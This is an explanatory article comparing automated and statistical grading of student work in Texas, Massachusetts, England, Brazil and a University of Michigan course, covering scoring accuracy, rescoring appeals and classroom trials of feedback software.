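Texas pupils take the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR) from third grade, at about eight years old, into high school. When the state redesigned the tests, it cut back the multiple-choice questions and put an essay in the reading test at every grade. Officials estimated that marking all the written answers by hand would take four to five times as many scorers and cost another $15 million to $20 million a year, according to News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025). Since December 2023 a program has marked the written answers first. The program depends on human marks, so the state collects new ones every spring. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that the state hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 and expected to need fewer than 2,000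 the next year.

Officials call the program an automated scoring engine and stress that it is not a chatbot. Like e-rater, it imitates human scores and has separate settings for each question.

### How Texas marks an answer

The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) and the technical report that the Texas Education Agency published on the spring 2024 tests describe the process:

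1. Pupils answer each new question in a field test that does not count towards their results. A group of educators picks sample answers that typify each score on the rubric, and human scorers use these to mark the rest.
2. The contractor, Cambium Assessment, trains the engine on those marks and tries it on answers it has not processed. It has to match human scorers as often as they match each other, and its scores must have a similar spread. For every score it also calculates a confidence value, which estimates how likely a person would be to give the same score.
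3. In the live test, the engine marks every answer. An essay of fewer than nine words gets a zero, and nobody reads it.
4. About 10% of the answers, picked at random, go to human scorers. So do answers with unusual features, such as vocabulary that was missing from the training set, and those whose confidence falls in the lowest tenth. The human score replaces the engine's.
5. While the testing season is still going on, Cambium retrains the engine on the first human marks from the random group and re-marks everything. Answers that look doubtful to the new version go to people as well.

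In spring 2024 the engine marked 9.69 million reading and writing answers, and people gave the final score on 28.2% of them. People score all answers in Spanish.

The human scorers do not see the engine's score, so it cannot anchor them the way it could have anchored the teacher in the invented class of 150. The agency also found that the engine agreed poorly with human scorers on the low-confidence answers, as it should if the confidence value works.

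But the confidence value estimates only how well the engine matches a human score, and the low-confidence answers are often those on the border between two scores. If the engine scores an essay badly wrong with high confidence, a person reads it only if it falls in the random 10% sample. The state can use the sample to estimate how often this happens, but only the essays in it are corrected. In 2024, about seven answers in ten had no human reader.

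### The argument about zeros

Complaints began with the first round, in December 2023, when many more students than before got zero for their writing. Agency officials pointed out that many of them were retaking the exam. The dispute continued after the next spring's results. WFAA, a local television station, reported that the share of Dallas fifth-graders with a zero on the essay had risen from 25% to 49% in a year. The state told NBC DFW that under the new rubric an off-topic essay gets zero even if its grammar is perfect, while the old one gave some credit for any attempt.

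That rubric came in with the redesigned tests in 2023, when people still did the marking, so it explains a rise from earlier years better than a rise between 2023 and 2024. But the state also said that zeros had become less common statewide in some grades, which counts against a fault in the whole engine. The passages and questions change every year, and harder ones would produce more zeros whether people or the computer marked them.

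A group of districts sued, arguing among other things that computer scoring had made the tests invalid. They lost in July 2025. The court's opinion quoted Andrew Ho, a Harvard professor who advises Texas on testing and gave evidence for the state. He blamed a real decline in achievement.

### What rescoring found

A district or parent who doubts a score can ask for a person to mark the answer again. The state charges $50 if the score stays the same and nothing if it changes. *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026) gives the statewide number of requests. *Texas STAAR Rescoring Requests Nearly Triple as Schools Challenge Computer Grading* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises that reporting and adds the latest results from Dallas.

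| Spring | Requests in Texas | Scores raised | Requests from Dallas | Raised in Dallas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2,758 | not reported | more than 4,600 | 43% |
| 2025 | 21,620 | nearly 6,200 (28%) by late July | 5,420 | 35% |
| 2026 | 64,489 | more than 13,300 (about 21%) | more than 5,100 | 34% |

(Dallas cannot have made more requests than the whole state in 2024, so the two figures for that year must count different things. The state's covers reading tests in spring only.)

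Thomas Jefferson High School in Dallas had 59 tests rescored in 2025, and 22 scores went up. Seven students moved from failing their English exam to passing it. One could stay in an athletics class, and another no longer had to give up an advanced course for a remedial one. Schools also benefit from higher scores, because the state grades them from A to F based largely on the tests and can take over a district after repeated failures. In 2026 Dallas officials estimated that rescoring had raised the ratings of five schools.

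Districts choose which answers to send for rescoring, so the table's range of a fifth to a third is not an error rate for all answers. The fee gives a district good reason to send only answers whose scores look too low or that come from students close to a pass. One district told the Tribune that it had sent in answers from students who were two points away from the next performance level. North East, a district in San Antonio, looked at its scores and sent none.

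Because a rescored mark can rise but not fall, ordinary disagreement between readers also raises some marks. Suppose two careful readers give the same essay different totals 40% of the time, and the second total is as likely to be higher as lower. Then a fifth of all rescored essays would go up even if the original marks were right on average. This hypothetical figure is close to the statewide result for 2026.

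The trend fits this explanation. Districts sent in about 42,900 more requests in 2026 than in 2025 and got about 7,100 more increases, or roughly one for every six extra requests. They presumably sent their strongest cases first, and the typical case became weaker as more districts joined in.

Human scorers had originally given 42% of the scores raised in 2026, though they mark only about a quarter of the answers. These figures don't allow a fair comparison of their accuracy with the engine's. The answers that reach human scorers include the borderline ones, where a second reader is most likely to disagree, and nobody has published how many of the rescoring requests concerned human-marked answers.

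Similarly, Chief Justice Scott Brister wrote for the court that rescoring shows whether the engine and a person agreed, "but not necessarily which one was 'right'".

The 2025 third-grade results are much harder to attribute to chance or careful selection. Dallas submitted about 450 third-grade tests for rescoring, and 85% came back higher, nearly 40% of them by four points or more on a ten-point scale. Random disagreement alone would raise at most half. The district could have increased the share that rose by choosing tests carefully, but only about 30% of the roughly 5,000 other tests it submitted came back higher. Statewide, around 70% of the rescored third-grade tests rose.

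The scale may partly explain the size of the jumps. Essays earn up to three points for ideas and two for grammar and spelling, the state doubles the total, and an essay with no points for ideas gets none for grammar. If a second reader gives the ideas one point instead of none, they can also award a point for grammar, and the pupil gains four points. The scale does not explain why so many third-graders' scores changed. "What happened in third grade?" asked Stephanie Elizalde, the Dallas superintendent. The agency's general reply, that writing scores vary and that districts send in likely cases, does not answer her question.

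The state's preferred figure is misleading in the other direction. San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026) reports that less than 0.5% of open-ended reading answers changed in 2026, but this counts every answer that nobody asked to have rescored as correct. The random sample that the state draws each year is better evidence than either number, because the answers aren't selected by request and the second scorer works blind. In 2024, all 24 questions met the agency's criteria in that sample. However, those criteria mostly measure agreement with human scorers over a whole question, and the agency and the engine's maker did the evaluation. The 2024 results also don't cover third grade in 2025.

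### Sending people the answers that matter most

Texas has since added a second way of choosing which essays people read. Starting with the December 2025 tests, it automatically sends the essay of any student within one point of the next performance level to a person for re-marking, the Texas Education Agency (2026) told districts. A state law, House Bill 8, does not require automatic hand rescoring until the 2027–28 school year, according to the agency's *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*.

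Routing by confidence sends human scorers the answers the engine is most likely to get wrong, while the new rule sends them those where a wrong score would do the most harm, whatever the engine's confidence. A student one point short of a pass now gets a second reading without anyone having to ask or pay for it. The rule helps only students just below a cutoff, however. If an essay that should have earned eight points got two, its writer may be too far from the next level to qualify and still has to rely on the school to notice the error.

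A less publicised check found more mistakes than all the rescoring requests. Every year content experts at the agency review typed answers of a word, a number or a phrase, which are marked by fixed rules about which answers to accept, not by the engine. In September 2026 the experts gave extra credit to about 27,200 students, 1.7% of the 1.6 million exams reviewed, as Texas Public Radio's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (2026) reported. In the agency's example, a student who typed "ferst" for "first" might now get the mark. The fault lay in the list of accepted answers, so one correction applied to every student who had typed the same thing, whereas rescoring an essay corrects only that essay's score.

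### A zero that should have been a six

In Massachusetts the computer made errors less often, but they were larger. A contractor, Cognia, marks the essays in the state's school tests, the Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System (MCAS), using a program trained on essays that people have already scored. People also mark 10% of the essays so that the state can compare the two scores.

In July 2025 a teacher at the Reilly Elementary School in Lowell compared some pupils' essays with their preliminary scores, thought the scores looked wrong, and told the principal and district leaders. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, the district's assistant superintendent, re-marked three of the essays. One score was off by one point and another by two. She raised the third from zero to six out of seven. The Massachusetts Department of Elementary and Secondary Education's *Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment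 System* page lists four points for the development of ideas and three for the conventions of English at that age.

The department investigated, and Cognia re-marked the affected essays by early August. About 1,400 of 750,000 essays, in 145 districts, had been scored incorrectly, according to Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025). That is nearly ten per district, though the department described it as one or two students in the average affected district. Perhaps one or two was typical and a few districts had many more.

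The department blamed a temporary "technical issue" and gave no further public explanation, so it is unclear whether the program scored these essays wrongly or something went wrong before it received them, such as a file arriving incomplete. When a nearly perfect essay gets a zero, an earlier fault seems more likely, because a program trained on scored essays usually makes smaller mistakes. A fault confined to certain files or days would also explain how one school found several bad scores when only about one essay in 540 was wrong across the state.

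Nor did the department say why the 10% human check missed the problem, but simple arithmetic suggests a reason. If the check was a random tenth, it covered 75,000 essays, about 140 of them wrongly marked. Suppose that people and the program normally differ by two points or more on 5% of essays, which is an invented but modest figure. The sample would then contain 3,750 large disagreements anyway, and another 140 would raise that number by less than 4%. Anyone watching the overall agreement rate would have seen nothing unusual. (This assumes that the fault affected the sampled essays like any others. If it arose after the comparison, the check could not have found it at all.)

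Crocker-Roberge suggested that checking 10% may be too little for tests with such high stakes. Doubling the sample would have given human markers about 280 bad scores to check instead of 140, but those scores would have changed the agreement rate just as little. A rule that sent a supervisor every essay scored zero by the computer and five or more by a human would probably have exposed the fault even at the present 10%. The department said that after the error was discovered, reviewers re-examined the spread of scores in random batches of essays, which is a better way to find a fault confined to certain batches.

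The teacher did not need any of this to question the score, because she knew the child's writing and saw a zero beside a good essay. Massachusetts sends preliminary results to districts for this kind of check before families get the full reports in the autumn.

### England's grades without exams

In March 2020 the government cancelled England's summer exams because of the pandemic, so there were no exam essays to check grades against. It told Ofqual, the exams regulator, to keep the spread of grades close to that of earlier years. For each subject, schools sent the exam boards the grade each student would probably have achieved and a ranking of the students within each grade.

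Ofqual expected teachers to grade generously on the whole. For A-levels, the exams that most English university applicants take at 18, it replaced the teachers' grades with grades from a statistical model. The model used the school's past results, the students' earlier exam results and the teachers' rankings, but did not mark any student work. It counts as automated scoring only because a computer's grade replaced a teacher's.

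For each school and subject the model first worked out what share of the students should get each grade. Ofqual's interim report, published on results day, gives a formula that simplifies to

$$s_k = c_k + r\,(q_k - p_k)$$

Here *s* is the share of this year's students who will get grade *k*, and *c* is the share who got it at the same school in recent years. The fraction *r* is the proportion of this year's students whose results were available for their GCSEs, the exams taken at 16. The share *q* is the model's forecast for this year's students, based on their GCSE results and the national relationship between GCSE and A-level grades, and *p* is the same forecast for the school's earlier students.

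At an invented school with 20 physics students, 25% of earlier students got an A or better. This year's students have stronger GCSEs, so 30% of them are forecast to get an A or better, compared with 20% for the earlier students. GCSE results are available for 80% of this year's students. The formula gives 25 + 0.8 × (30 − 20) = 33%, or 6.6 students. The top six in the teachers' ranking get an A or better, and the seventh is a borderline case, decided in a later step using national grade boundaries. If the teachers had thought nine students deserved an A, the eighth and ninth get a B, however good their work was. At a school where nobody had ever earned an A*, the top grade, an exceptional student could get one only if the whole group's GCSE results were strong enough to create a place.

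The model did not do this with very small groups, because the past results of three or four students predict very little. Schools with five or fewer entries in a subject, counting earlier years as well as 2020, kept their teachers' grades. With between five and 15 entries, the model combined the teachers' grades with its own, and above 15 it used only the teachers' ranking. Private schools have more small classes, so they kept more of their teachers' grades. The share of their entries graded A or A* rose by 4.7 percentage points, compared with 2.0 at comprehensive schools.

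On 13 August the model's A-level grades came out. The model had lowered 39.1% of the teachers' grades, around 280,000, and raised 2.2%. Most of the reductions were by one grade, but 3.5% of all grades fell by two or three. After four days of protest, Ofqual withdrew these results and gave each student the higher of the teacher's grade and the model's. The same rule applied to the GCSE results due later that week.

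Ofqual argued that relying on teachers' grades would also have been unfair. Those grades would have put about 38% of entries at A or A*, compared with about 25% in 2019, while the model held the figure to about 28%. Students at schools that had graded cautiously would have lost out to students at schools that had not, and students from other years would have lost out to the 2020 group in competition for places and jobs. Both points are fair, and the unfairness between years proved hard to deal with once grades had risen. Ofqual also said it had looked for bias against disadvantaged groups and found no sign that the model had introduced any.

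But a steady national total does not show that students got the right grades, just as a good average did not show this for the models at Durham. Ofqual tested its model by predicting the 2019 grades. It had no teachers' rankings for that year, so it ranked the students by their real exam results. Even with that advantage, the model gave many of them the wrong grade. In September Roger Taylor, Ofqual's chair, told a committee of MPs that the fundamental mistake had been to believe the public would ever accept the plan.

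### Who could notice a mistake, and what a challenge cost

| | Texas | Massachusetts | England, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What set the mark | Engine, with people marking about a quarter | Program, with people checking 10% | Past results and teachers' rankings |
| Who could spot an error | Schools and parents with the answer in front of them | Teachers with the essays, before families saw results | Nobody, by reading work |
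| Who could challenge | District, also on a parent's behalf | District | School, on narrow grounds |
| Price of a challenge | $50 if the score stays the same | No fee reported | Fees, which the government then promised to cover |

In Texas, parents can look up their child's answers and scores on a state website, according to the Texas Education Agency's *TEA Releases Spring 2026 STAAR® Results for Grades 3–8* (2026). But few parents know what a three-point answer looks like, and the district has to file any rescoring request. Ben Jones, the principal of Thomas Jefferson High, said families at his school, most of them on low incomes, were unlikely to risk $50 on rescoring, and he was grateful that Dallas took the risk for them. By the 2025 figures, the district paid about $176,000 for some 3,500 requests that changed nothing. In a district with less money, or with a superintendent who had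 not heard of the process, the students whose scores changed would have kept their original ones. Allison Matney, who directs the Texas Center for School Accountability, attributed the growth in requests to superintendents talking to each other.

Timing also makes it harder to challenge a mark. Arlington, another Texas district, sent in 4,370 requests on time, but the district told the Star-Telegram that the state's first school ratings left them out. After it appealed, six schools moved up a letter grade and 38 others gained points, according to CBS News' *Dozens of Arlington ISD campuses get improved ratings after appeal to TEA*. English students had even less time, because universities were filling places in the days after the results.

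The English students also had weaker grounds for appeal. They could not appeal themselves. Their schools could appeal if the exam board had used the wrong data or if the school's past results were a poor guide to that year's group, but not because they thought a student deserved a better grade. Just before results day, the government promised that practice exams could support an appeal. Ofqual published rules for this on the Saturday after results day and suspended them the same evening. A person could read the Lowell essay and judge whether it deserved a six, but even a generous appeals process could not have established what an English student would have scored in an exam that never took place.

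All three systems relied on the people harmed by a scoring mistake to find it. A pupil whose score was too high had no reason to report it, and in Texas the score could not go down even if someone did.

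## Brazil: computer feedback on essays with and without human graders

In Brazil, people still mark the essays in the national university entrance exam, the Exame Nacional do Ensino Médio (ENEM). In a 2019 trial, a computer marked only the practice essays that students wrote at school in the months before the exam. A wrong score could lead a student to work on the wrong thing, but universities did not receive these scores.

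Ferman, Lima and Riva (2020), in *Experimental Evidence on Artificial Intelligence in the Classroom*, describe an exam that about 5 million people took that year. Students write an argument about a social problem, such as unequal access to cinemas, and finish by proposing a policy to deal with it. Markers give up to 200 points, in steps of 40, for each of five skills. Two people mark every essay, and a third marks it if their totals differ by more than 100 points or their scores for any skill differ by more than 80. Ferman, Lima and Riva group the skills into syntax (correct formal Portuguese and clear links between sentences), analysis (understanding the topic and building an argument) and the policy proposal.

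Private school students score 43% higher than public school students on the essay, compared with 13% to 21% higher on the multiple-choice tests. The gap is 80% on the policy proposal alone. Practice might narrow the gap, but public school teachers have little time to mark practice essays.

### The petition against machine scoring, and the economists' answer

In early 2013, the group HumanReaders.Org launched a petition against machine scoring of essays in high-stakes tests (Teaching and Learning in Higher Ed blog, 2013). *Professionals Against Machine Scoring of Student Essays in High-Stakes Assessment* (Sassi and Gere, 2014) reprints the text. The petitioners argue that computers cannot read. They say that scoring programs rate surface features such as word size and essay length, miss real errors, flag errors that do not exist, and discriminate against minority groups and second-language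 writers. They also accuse testing companies of blocking independent research.

The petitioners reject computer scoring even when it is paired with a human marker. Most of their six demands concern tests, but they also ask schools to stop buying scoring programs and teachers to stop using machine scores to "shape or inform instruction in the classroom". *Machine Scoring Fails the Test*, a statement by NCTE, the American council of English teachers, cites the petition in support of its case.

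The complaint about surface features was fair for many programs of the time. Page's best predictors, for example, were measures of word length. But the petitioners asked whether a program can do what a reader does, and Ferman and colleagues think it more useful to ask whether students write better once their class uses such a program.

The reasoning comes from labour economics, which treats a job as a bundle of tasks. Some tasks are routine, meaning that someone can write down rules for them, and computers tend to take these over. This leaves people more time for tasks that are not routine, such as interpreting an argument or advising a student. Marking an essay involves both kinds. If a program finds the spelling mistakes and estimates the quality, the teacher can talk with the student about whether the argument works. The student might then improve at skills that the program cannot judge.

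This could easily fail in practice. Teachers might hand over the whole job and talk to students less, or distrust the program and ignore it. They might also use the free time to go home earlier, which would benefit them without improving the essays. The economists registered their hypotheses in advance and collected data on each possibility.

### Two versions of the same platform

The trial covered about 19,000 final-year students in 178 public schools in the state of Espírito Santo. The state's education department chose schools that seemed ready for online technology, and only one of them was rural. It sent 8,000 laptops to the schools, including those that would not get the platform, so extra computers cannot explain the results. The researchers then randomly assigned 55 schools to a version of the platform with hired graders, 55 to a version without them, and 68 to a comparison group.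 The company behind the platform could not supply graders to more than 55 schools.

Over the year, students using either version wrote five practice essays online. As soon as a student submitted an essay, the platform counted its words, spelling mistakes and informal phrases, looked for the elements of a policy proposal, and placed it on a five-level bar.

In the software-only schools, students also saw a predicted score out of 1,000 and a comment on each skill. The program picked each comment at random from a bank suited to the predicted score for that skill.

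In the grader schools, the program did not show its predicted score. A grader, who earned 3.50 reais (about $0.85) per essay, saw the error counts and marked each of the five skills. For each mark, the grader saw a suggested comment from the company's bank, much as teaching assistants did in a Michigan trial. The grader could also annotate the essay and had to add a general comment. About three working days after submitting, the student got a text message saying the marks were ready.

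Teachers saw the same screens in both versions. They could see who had started and finished, which grammar mistakes were common in the class, and every student's essay with its marks. They could choose whether to count the scores towards the course grade.

The software predates today's language models and, like e-rater, scored essays on measured features. Results from 2019 are therefore weak evidence of how good a current system's comments would be.

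More than 95% of teachers used the platform for each of the five essays, though the state did not require it, and 75% to 80% of students submitted each one. The teachers did not know there were two versions. In the schools with human graders, 70% of the students who submitted the first essay came back to see the grader's marks, but by the fifth essay only half did.

### What happened to the exam scores

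Ferman and colleagues measured the results with two essays that the platform did not mark. One was the official ENEM essay. Students wrote the other, in the same format, about three weeks earlier, and an independent testing firm marked it. Some earlier trials of such software measured success by the program's own scores, so students who had only learned how to raise those scores would have looked like better writers.

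The table gives effect sizes, meaning the difference from the comparison schools in standard deviations.

| | Grader schools | Software-only schools |
|---|---|---|
| Whole essay | 0.094 | 0.094 |
| Syntax | 0.066 | 0.056 |
| Analysis | 0.042 (not statistically significant) | 0.061 |
| Policy proposal | 0.161 | 0.143 |

J-PAL's *Artificial intelligence to strengthen high school students’ writing skills*, a case study by the research network that helped to fund the trial, reports an overall gain of 17 points out of 1,000. Markers score each skill in steps of 40, so this is the average gain if about two in five students went up one step on one skill. With this gain, a student in the middle of the ranking would overtake about four in every hundred students. The economists find that the gain closes about 9% of the gap between public and private schools on the essay as a whole and 20% on the policy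 proposal, assuming private school scores stay the same.

By chance, the last practice topic, art and social change, resembled the official topic, access to cinema. Results were similar on the other essay, which was about Brazilian Portuguese and national identity, so the resemblance does not explain the gain.

The large effect on the policy proposal surprised the economists, who regard it as the most sophisticated of the skills. The proposal may also be the easiest skill to coach. The platform searched every draft for the elements of a proposal, and a student reminded of them five times may learn to include them without reasoning any better. Judging by the spread of scores in 2018, the proposal accounted for seven or eight of the 17 points, though it is one of five skills.

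The other tests are consistent with coaching. The platform had no detectable effect on a narrative essay that students wrote on the same day as the unofficial ENEM essay, though a general improvement in writing should have raised those scores too. The estimate for the software-only schools is imprecise, however, and allows a gain of up to about 0.13 on the narrative essay, so the test does not rule out a general improvement. The platform also had no detectable effect on tests of reading, maths and science, and Ferman and colleagues were relieved to find no harm to those subjects. Whether or not the 17-point gain on the ENEM essay came from coaching, it is useful to a student who needs a university place.

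The quarter of students who started with the weakest Portuguese seem to have gained least, with gains of 0.04 in the grader schools and 0.03 in the software-only schools, compared with 0.10 to 0.15 for the other three quarters. The difference could be chance, since it is not statistically significant once the economists adjust for the number of subgroups they compared. They also found no clear difference in gains by race, household income or sex. This does not answer the petitioners' charge of discrimination, which is about whether the scores themselves are fair.

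### What teachers did with the marked essays

Students reported how many practice essays they had written that year and what had happened to them.

| Per student | Comparison schools | Grader schools | Software-only schools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays written | 4.9 | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| Essays that got comments | 3.4 | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| Essays that got a grade | 3.7 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Graded essays discussed with the teacher | 2.3 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
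| Found the comments very useful | 44% | 50% | 45% |

Students discussed about a third more essays with their teachers, whereas they would have discussed fewer if teachers had handed the whole job to the platform. Ferman and colleagues see this increase as support for their argument that automating the routine part of marking moves teachers towards individual discussion.

The figures support a weaker version of this claim. Students discussed about 62% of their graded essays with the teacher in the comparison schools, and 57% to 59% in the other two groups. Teachers in those two groups did not discuss a larger share of the graded essays, but there were more graded essays and they kept up with them. That is still a good result, because a teacher who relies on a computer's grades could easily stop having these conversations.

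The extra discussion was also small in absolute terms. The trial had about 60 students per teacher, so 0.8 more discussions per student comes to around 50 a year for each teacher. At an assumed five minutes each, that is about four hours.

It is less clear where the time came from. Students submitted nearly four essays each on the platform but wrote only about one and a half more in total, which suggests that the platform replaced two or three essays that teachers would otherwise have set. Yet teachers reported no clear fall in their marking hours. The comparison group spent about six hours a week on essays, and the estimated saving was under half an hour in both versions. These teachers had other classes too, and the survey was small, so it could have missed a saving of an hour or more.

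J-PAL's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Learning in Brazil* says that teachers in the trial moved working hours from routine to nonroutine tasks. The evidence for this shift comes from the students, not from the teachers' own reports. Teachers reported that the share of their time spent preparing classes and supporting individual students rose by about two percentage points, from 37%, which is well within chance. The hours they reported giving to individual support fell slightly, also within chance.

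Seeing the scores did not clearly improve teachers' knowledge of their classes. When teachers in the comparison schools guessed their students' average ENEM essay score, they were off by 86 points. Guesses in the software-only schools were about 30 points closer, and those in the grader schools were no better, but neither difference is statistically reliable. The economists did not count how often teachers disagreed with a score, so we cannot tell from the trial whether teachers caught the program's mistakes.

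### Less time pressure, but only among the teachers who answered

In the grader schools, 9% of teachers said their time for teaching writing was very insufficient, compared with 23% in the comparison schools. Teachers in the grader schools also reported working about an hour less a week outside school, though this result was only marginally significant. Neither measure changed in the software-only schools.

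This would make sense if the hired graders took over work that teachers in the software-only schools still had to do. But about 12% of teachers in the comparison schools and nearly 20% in the grader schools did not answer the phone survey. Overloaded teachers are probably the least likely to answer. If the most overloaded teachers in the grader schools did not answer, the remaining teachers would look less pressed even if the graders had saved nobody any time.

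To see how much the missing answers could matter, the economists dropped teachers from the comparison group until its response rate matched. They did this once by dropping the teachers with the most time and once by dropping those with the least, which gives the range of results that the missing answers allow. On an index combining writing, grammar and literature, the original estimate was an improvement of 0.26 standard deviations, and the range runs from a worsening of 0.17 to an improvement of 0.44. For hours worked outside school, the range runs from 1.3 fewer to 1.0 more. Ferman and colleagues therefore call the result suggestive and say they cannot rule out attrition as the explanation.

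### Whether the classes needed a person at all

The trial does not show that people are unnecessary, even though scores rose by the same amount with and without the human graders.

The best estimate is that the graders added 0.006 standard deviations to the exam score beyond the software's effect, with a standard error of 0.042. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a loss of about 0.08 to a gain of about 0.09, and a gain of 0.09 would double the effect of the software. The economists detected no benefit from the graders but did not rule one out. The graders were paid at most 17.50 reais (a little over $4) per student for the year, not counting the cost of recruiting and supervising them, so a gain of even a few hundredths of a standard deviation might be worth the expense.

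The study was also a limited test of what human graders can add. The graders did not know the students and took some of their comments from the same bank as the program. Their marks arrived days later, when up to half of the students no longer looked. Students rated the comments from the grader schools more highly, but this difference also loses significance after correction for multiple comparisons. Careful comments from someone who knew the class might have done more.

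Most importantly, every class had a teacher. In the software-only schools, teachers could read the essays, explain puzzling scores and talk to students about their arguments, and students say they did. Ferman and colleagues say their design cannot tell whether the software needed human judgement, which teachers supplied in the schools without graders, or worked regardless of what teachers did. They think it more likely that the software needed human judgement, because teachers discussed more essays.

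Ferman, Lima and Riva (2021) put this more firmly in the abstract of *Artificial Intelligence, Teacher Tasks and Individualized Pedagogy*, a later version of the paper. They conclude that teachers shifted towards nonroutine work and that this helped to get round some of the limits of the software. But the two technologies are the same, so the trial still has no group of students who used the platform without a teacher, which would be needed to settle the matter.

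Extra practice is another possible explanation. Students with the platform wrote about 30% more essays, and writing more may help even if the scores and comments are poor. A comparison group that wrote the same number of essays without automatic feedback would have separated the effect of practice from the effect of feedback. This distinction hardly matters to a head teacher deciding whether to buy the platform, because the extra practice comes with it, but it does matter to anyone who wants to use the trial as evidence that computer scores are good.

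Some of the petitioners' objections therefore still stand. The trial did not test whether the program's scores were accurate or fair, and it left the high-stakes marking to people, as the petitioners wanted. But it does count against their advice to teachers, because a program with the kind of limitations they described raised the scores students received from human graders, in classes where teachers stayed involved.

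### The platform since the trial

The platform is called Letrus. According to J-PAL, the state used the trial's results to justify buying the software-only version from 2020, and in 2022 it announced that all final-year students in its public schools would get it. Officials liked the lower cost and the immediate feedback. More than 100,000 students had enrolled by 2024.

On average, 50% of students submitted essays in 2022 and 60% in 2023, compared with 75% to 80% in the 2019 trial. If the gain depends on submitting essays, then at 60% the effect would be nearer 0.07 standard deviations than 0.09, and less if teachers also discuss fewer essays than during the trial. J-PAL gives no figure for those discussions since 2019, although the economists thought they might explain the rest of the result.

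The software has probably changed too. *Agenciamento e autoria na escrita mediada por inteligência artificial*, by Tessinari de Abreu and Bomfante dos Santos, describes Letrus as one of the platforms built on large language models. If so, the trial tested a different program from the one students use today. A language model can comment on a student's own argument instead of choosing a stock remark, which might make its feedback more useful, or might lead teachers to think they no longer need to discuss the essay. Tessinari de Abreu and Bomfante dos Santos are studying the platform's use with final-year students in Espírito Santo, and they worry that automatic correction against ENEM's criteria turns rewriting into a mechanical exercise. They report no scores that would show this effect, though it would fit the lack of gain on the narrative essay.

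Other states have adopted the platform, including Mato Grosso and Goiás in 2024, and the company cites the 2019 results when it approaches new states. Startupi's *Edtech Letrus atinge 1,2 milhão de estudantes e projeta consolidação no letramento* (2026) reports that Letrus had reached 1.2 million students by September 2026, and that the company reports better ENEM results in partner states. Scores in a state can rise for many reasons, so such reports are much weaker evidence than a trial with randomly chosen schools.

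J-PAL's case study describes plans for a second trial, in the state of Ceará, with about 100,000 students from all three years of high school. It would run from 2024 to 2026 and follow students into university and work. USAID, the American aid agency that the government closed in 2025, was to fund the trial.

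## Michigan: suggested comments for teaching assistants in a course of 354 students

*AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) describes a University of Michigan trial of FeedbackWriter, a program that suggests comments to teaching assistants while they mark essays. The trial ran from January to April 2025 in an introductory economics course with 354 students in 11 sections, each with one assistant and about 32 students. The researchers logged every click, whereas the Brazilian economists did not count how often anyone overruled the computer.

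The students wrote two essays. In the first they analysed either a price floor for almond milk or a tax on farmers' water, and in the second they found a market failure in the news and proposed a remedy. For each essay they submitted a draft and revised it after receiving comments, which made 1,366 essays in all. The researchers randomly split the assistants and their sections into two groups. One group used FeedbackWriter for the first assignment while the other used a matching interface without suggestions, and they swapped for the second. Both groups had the same rubric and a stock of comments from earlier semesters.

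### One rubric item, step by step

The rubric had about 35 items per essay. One required the student to identify almond milk and oat milk as "substitutes in consumption", meaning goods that buyers use in place of each other. A student might write only that the two are substitutes.

1. FeedbackWriter sends the essay and the item to GPT-4o and has it list every sentence in which the student attempts the point. The screen highlights those sentences, and the assistant can move the highlighting.
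2. The model then decides whether the essay meets the item. Its instructions are to count an item as met only if every required element and term is present and correct, and to write out its reasons before the verdict. The verdict appears as a coloured checkbox, which the assistant can flip.
3. The model drafts a comment. If the item is met, the comment is praise. If not, it is a question that hints at the gap without giving away the answer. Flipping the checkbox swaps one kind for the other. Beside the draft is the stock comment for the same item.

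The comment box and the score are still blank. The assistant can click to insert either comment, edit it, get another draft or type her own. In a similar case, an assistant took the model's question about how consumers choose between the milks and added "What kind of substitutes are they?"

Students therefore saw only what an assistant had chosen to show them. But only the comment and the score start out empty. The verdict on each item is already on the screen when the assistant gets to it, and stands unless she changes it.

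### Better revisions, the same test results

| | With suggestions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, first draft | 47% | 50% |
| Average score, final draft | 69% | 67% |
| Comments per first draft, assignment 1 | 10.5 | 6.6 |
| Comments per first draft, assignment 2 | 15.1 | 7.5 |
| Words of feedback per essay | 286 | 157 |
| Average score on the later test | 59% | 56% |

Lu and colleagues find that the suggestions raised final draft scores by 5 percentage points, or roughly two more rubric items, after adjusting for first-draft quality, the assignment, and differences between students and between assistants. They report an effect size of 0.5 and compare it to moving a student from the 50th to the 70th percentile.

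That comparison overstates the effect. Final drafts had a standard deviation of 17 points, so 5 points is an effect size of about 0.3, which would move an average student to about the 62nd percentile. The figure of 0.5 implies a standard deviation of about 10 points, presumably what remains after the statistical model removes the differences between students. The certainty is probably overstated too, because only 11 assistants took part and the model does not account for an assistant doing a better job on one assignment than on the other.

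Gains were about half a point larger for each of the program's critical suggestions that an assistant inserted. Praise from the program, stock comments and the assistants' own extra comments made no detectable difference. This part of the result is not experimental, because the assistants chose how many suggestions to use, and those who inserted many may also have read more carefully.

The day after the final draft was due, students could take a short test on the same economics for extra credit. People marked it without knowing which group a student had been in. Students whose assistants had suggestions scored higher on average before adjustment, but only because more of the other group's tests came from the second, much harder round. After the researchers adjusted for this, the difference was less than one percentage point and could easily be due to chance. They suggest that one revision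 gives students only one chance to practise each idea, which is too little to produce a measurable gain on a test. That is a reasonable explanation, but the score on the revised essay is still the only result showing a benefit to students.

### A scorer built like the tool

That score came from GPT-4o rather than the teaching staff. The researchers ran every draft through the model, using the same procedure that supplied FeedbackWriter's verdicts, and added up the items met. They didn't use the assistants' marks because those on first drafts were provisional and the assistants differed a lot in how severely they marked.

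But this makes the test partly circular. Suppose GPT-4o applies a rubric item in a slightly odd way, flags an essay to the teaching assistant as failing it, and drafts a comment on that basis. If the assistant inserts the comment and the student adds the missing sentence, GPT-4o counts the item as met. The score goes up whether or not an economist would think the essay had improved. Students in the other group got comments based on a person's reading of the rubric, so they had no such help in satisfying the scorer.

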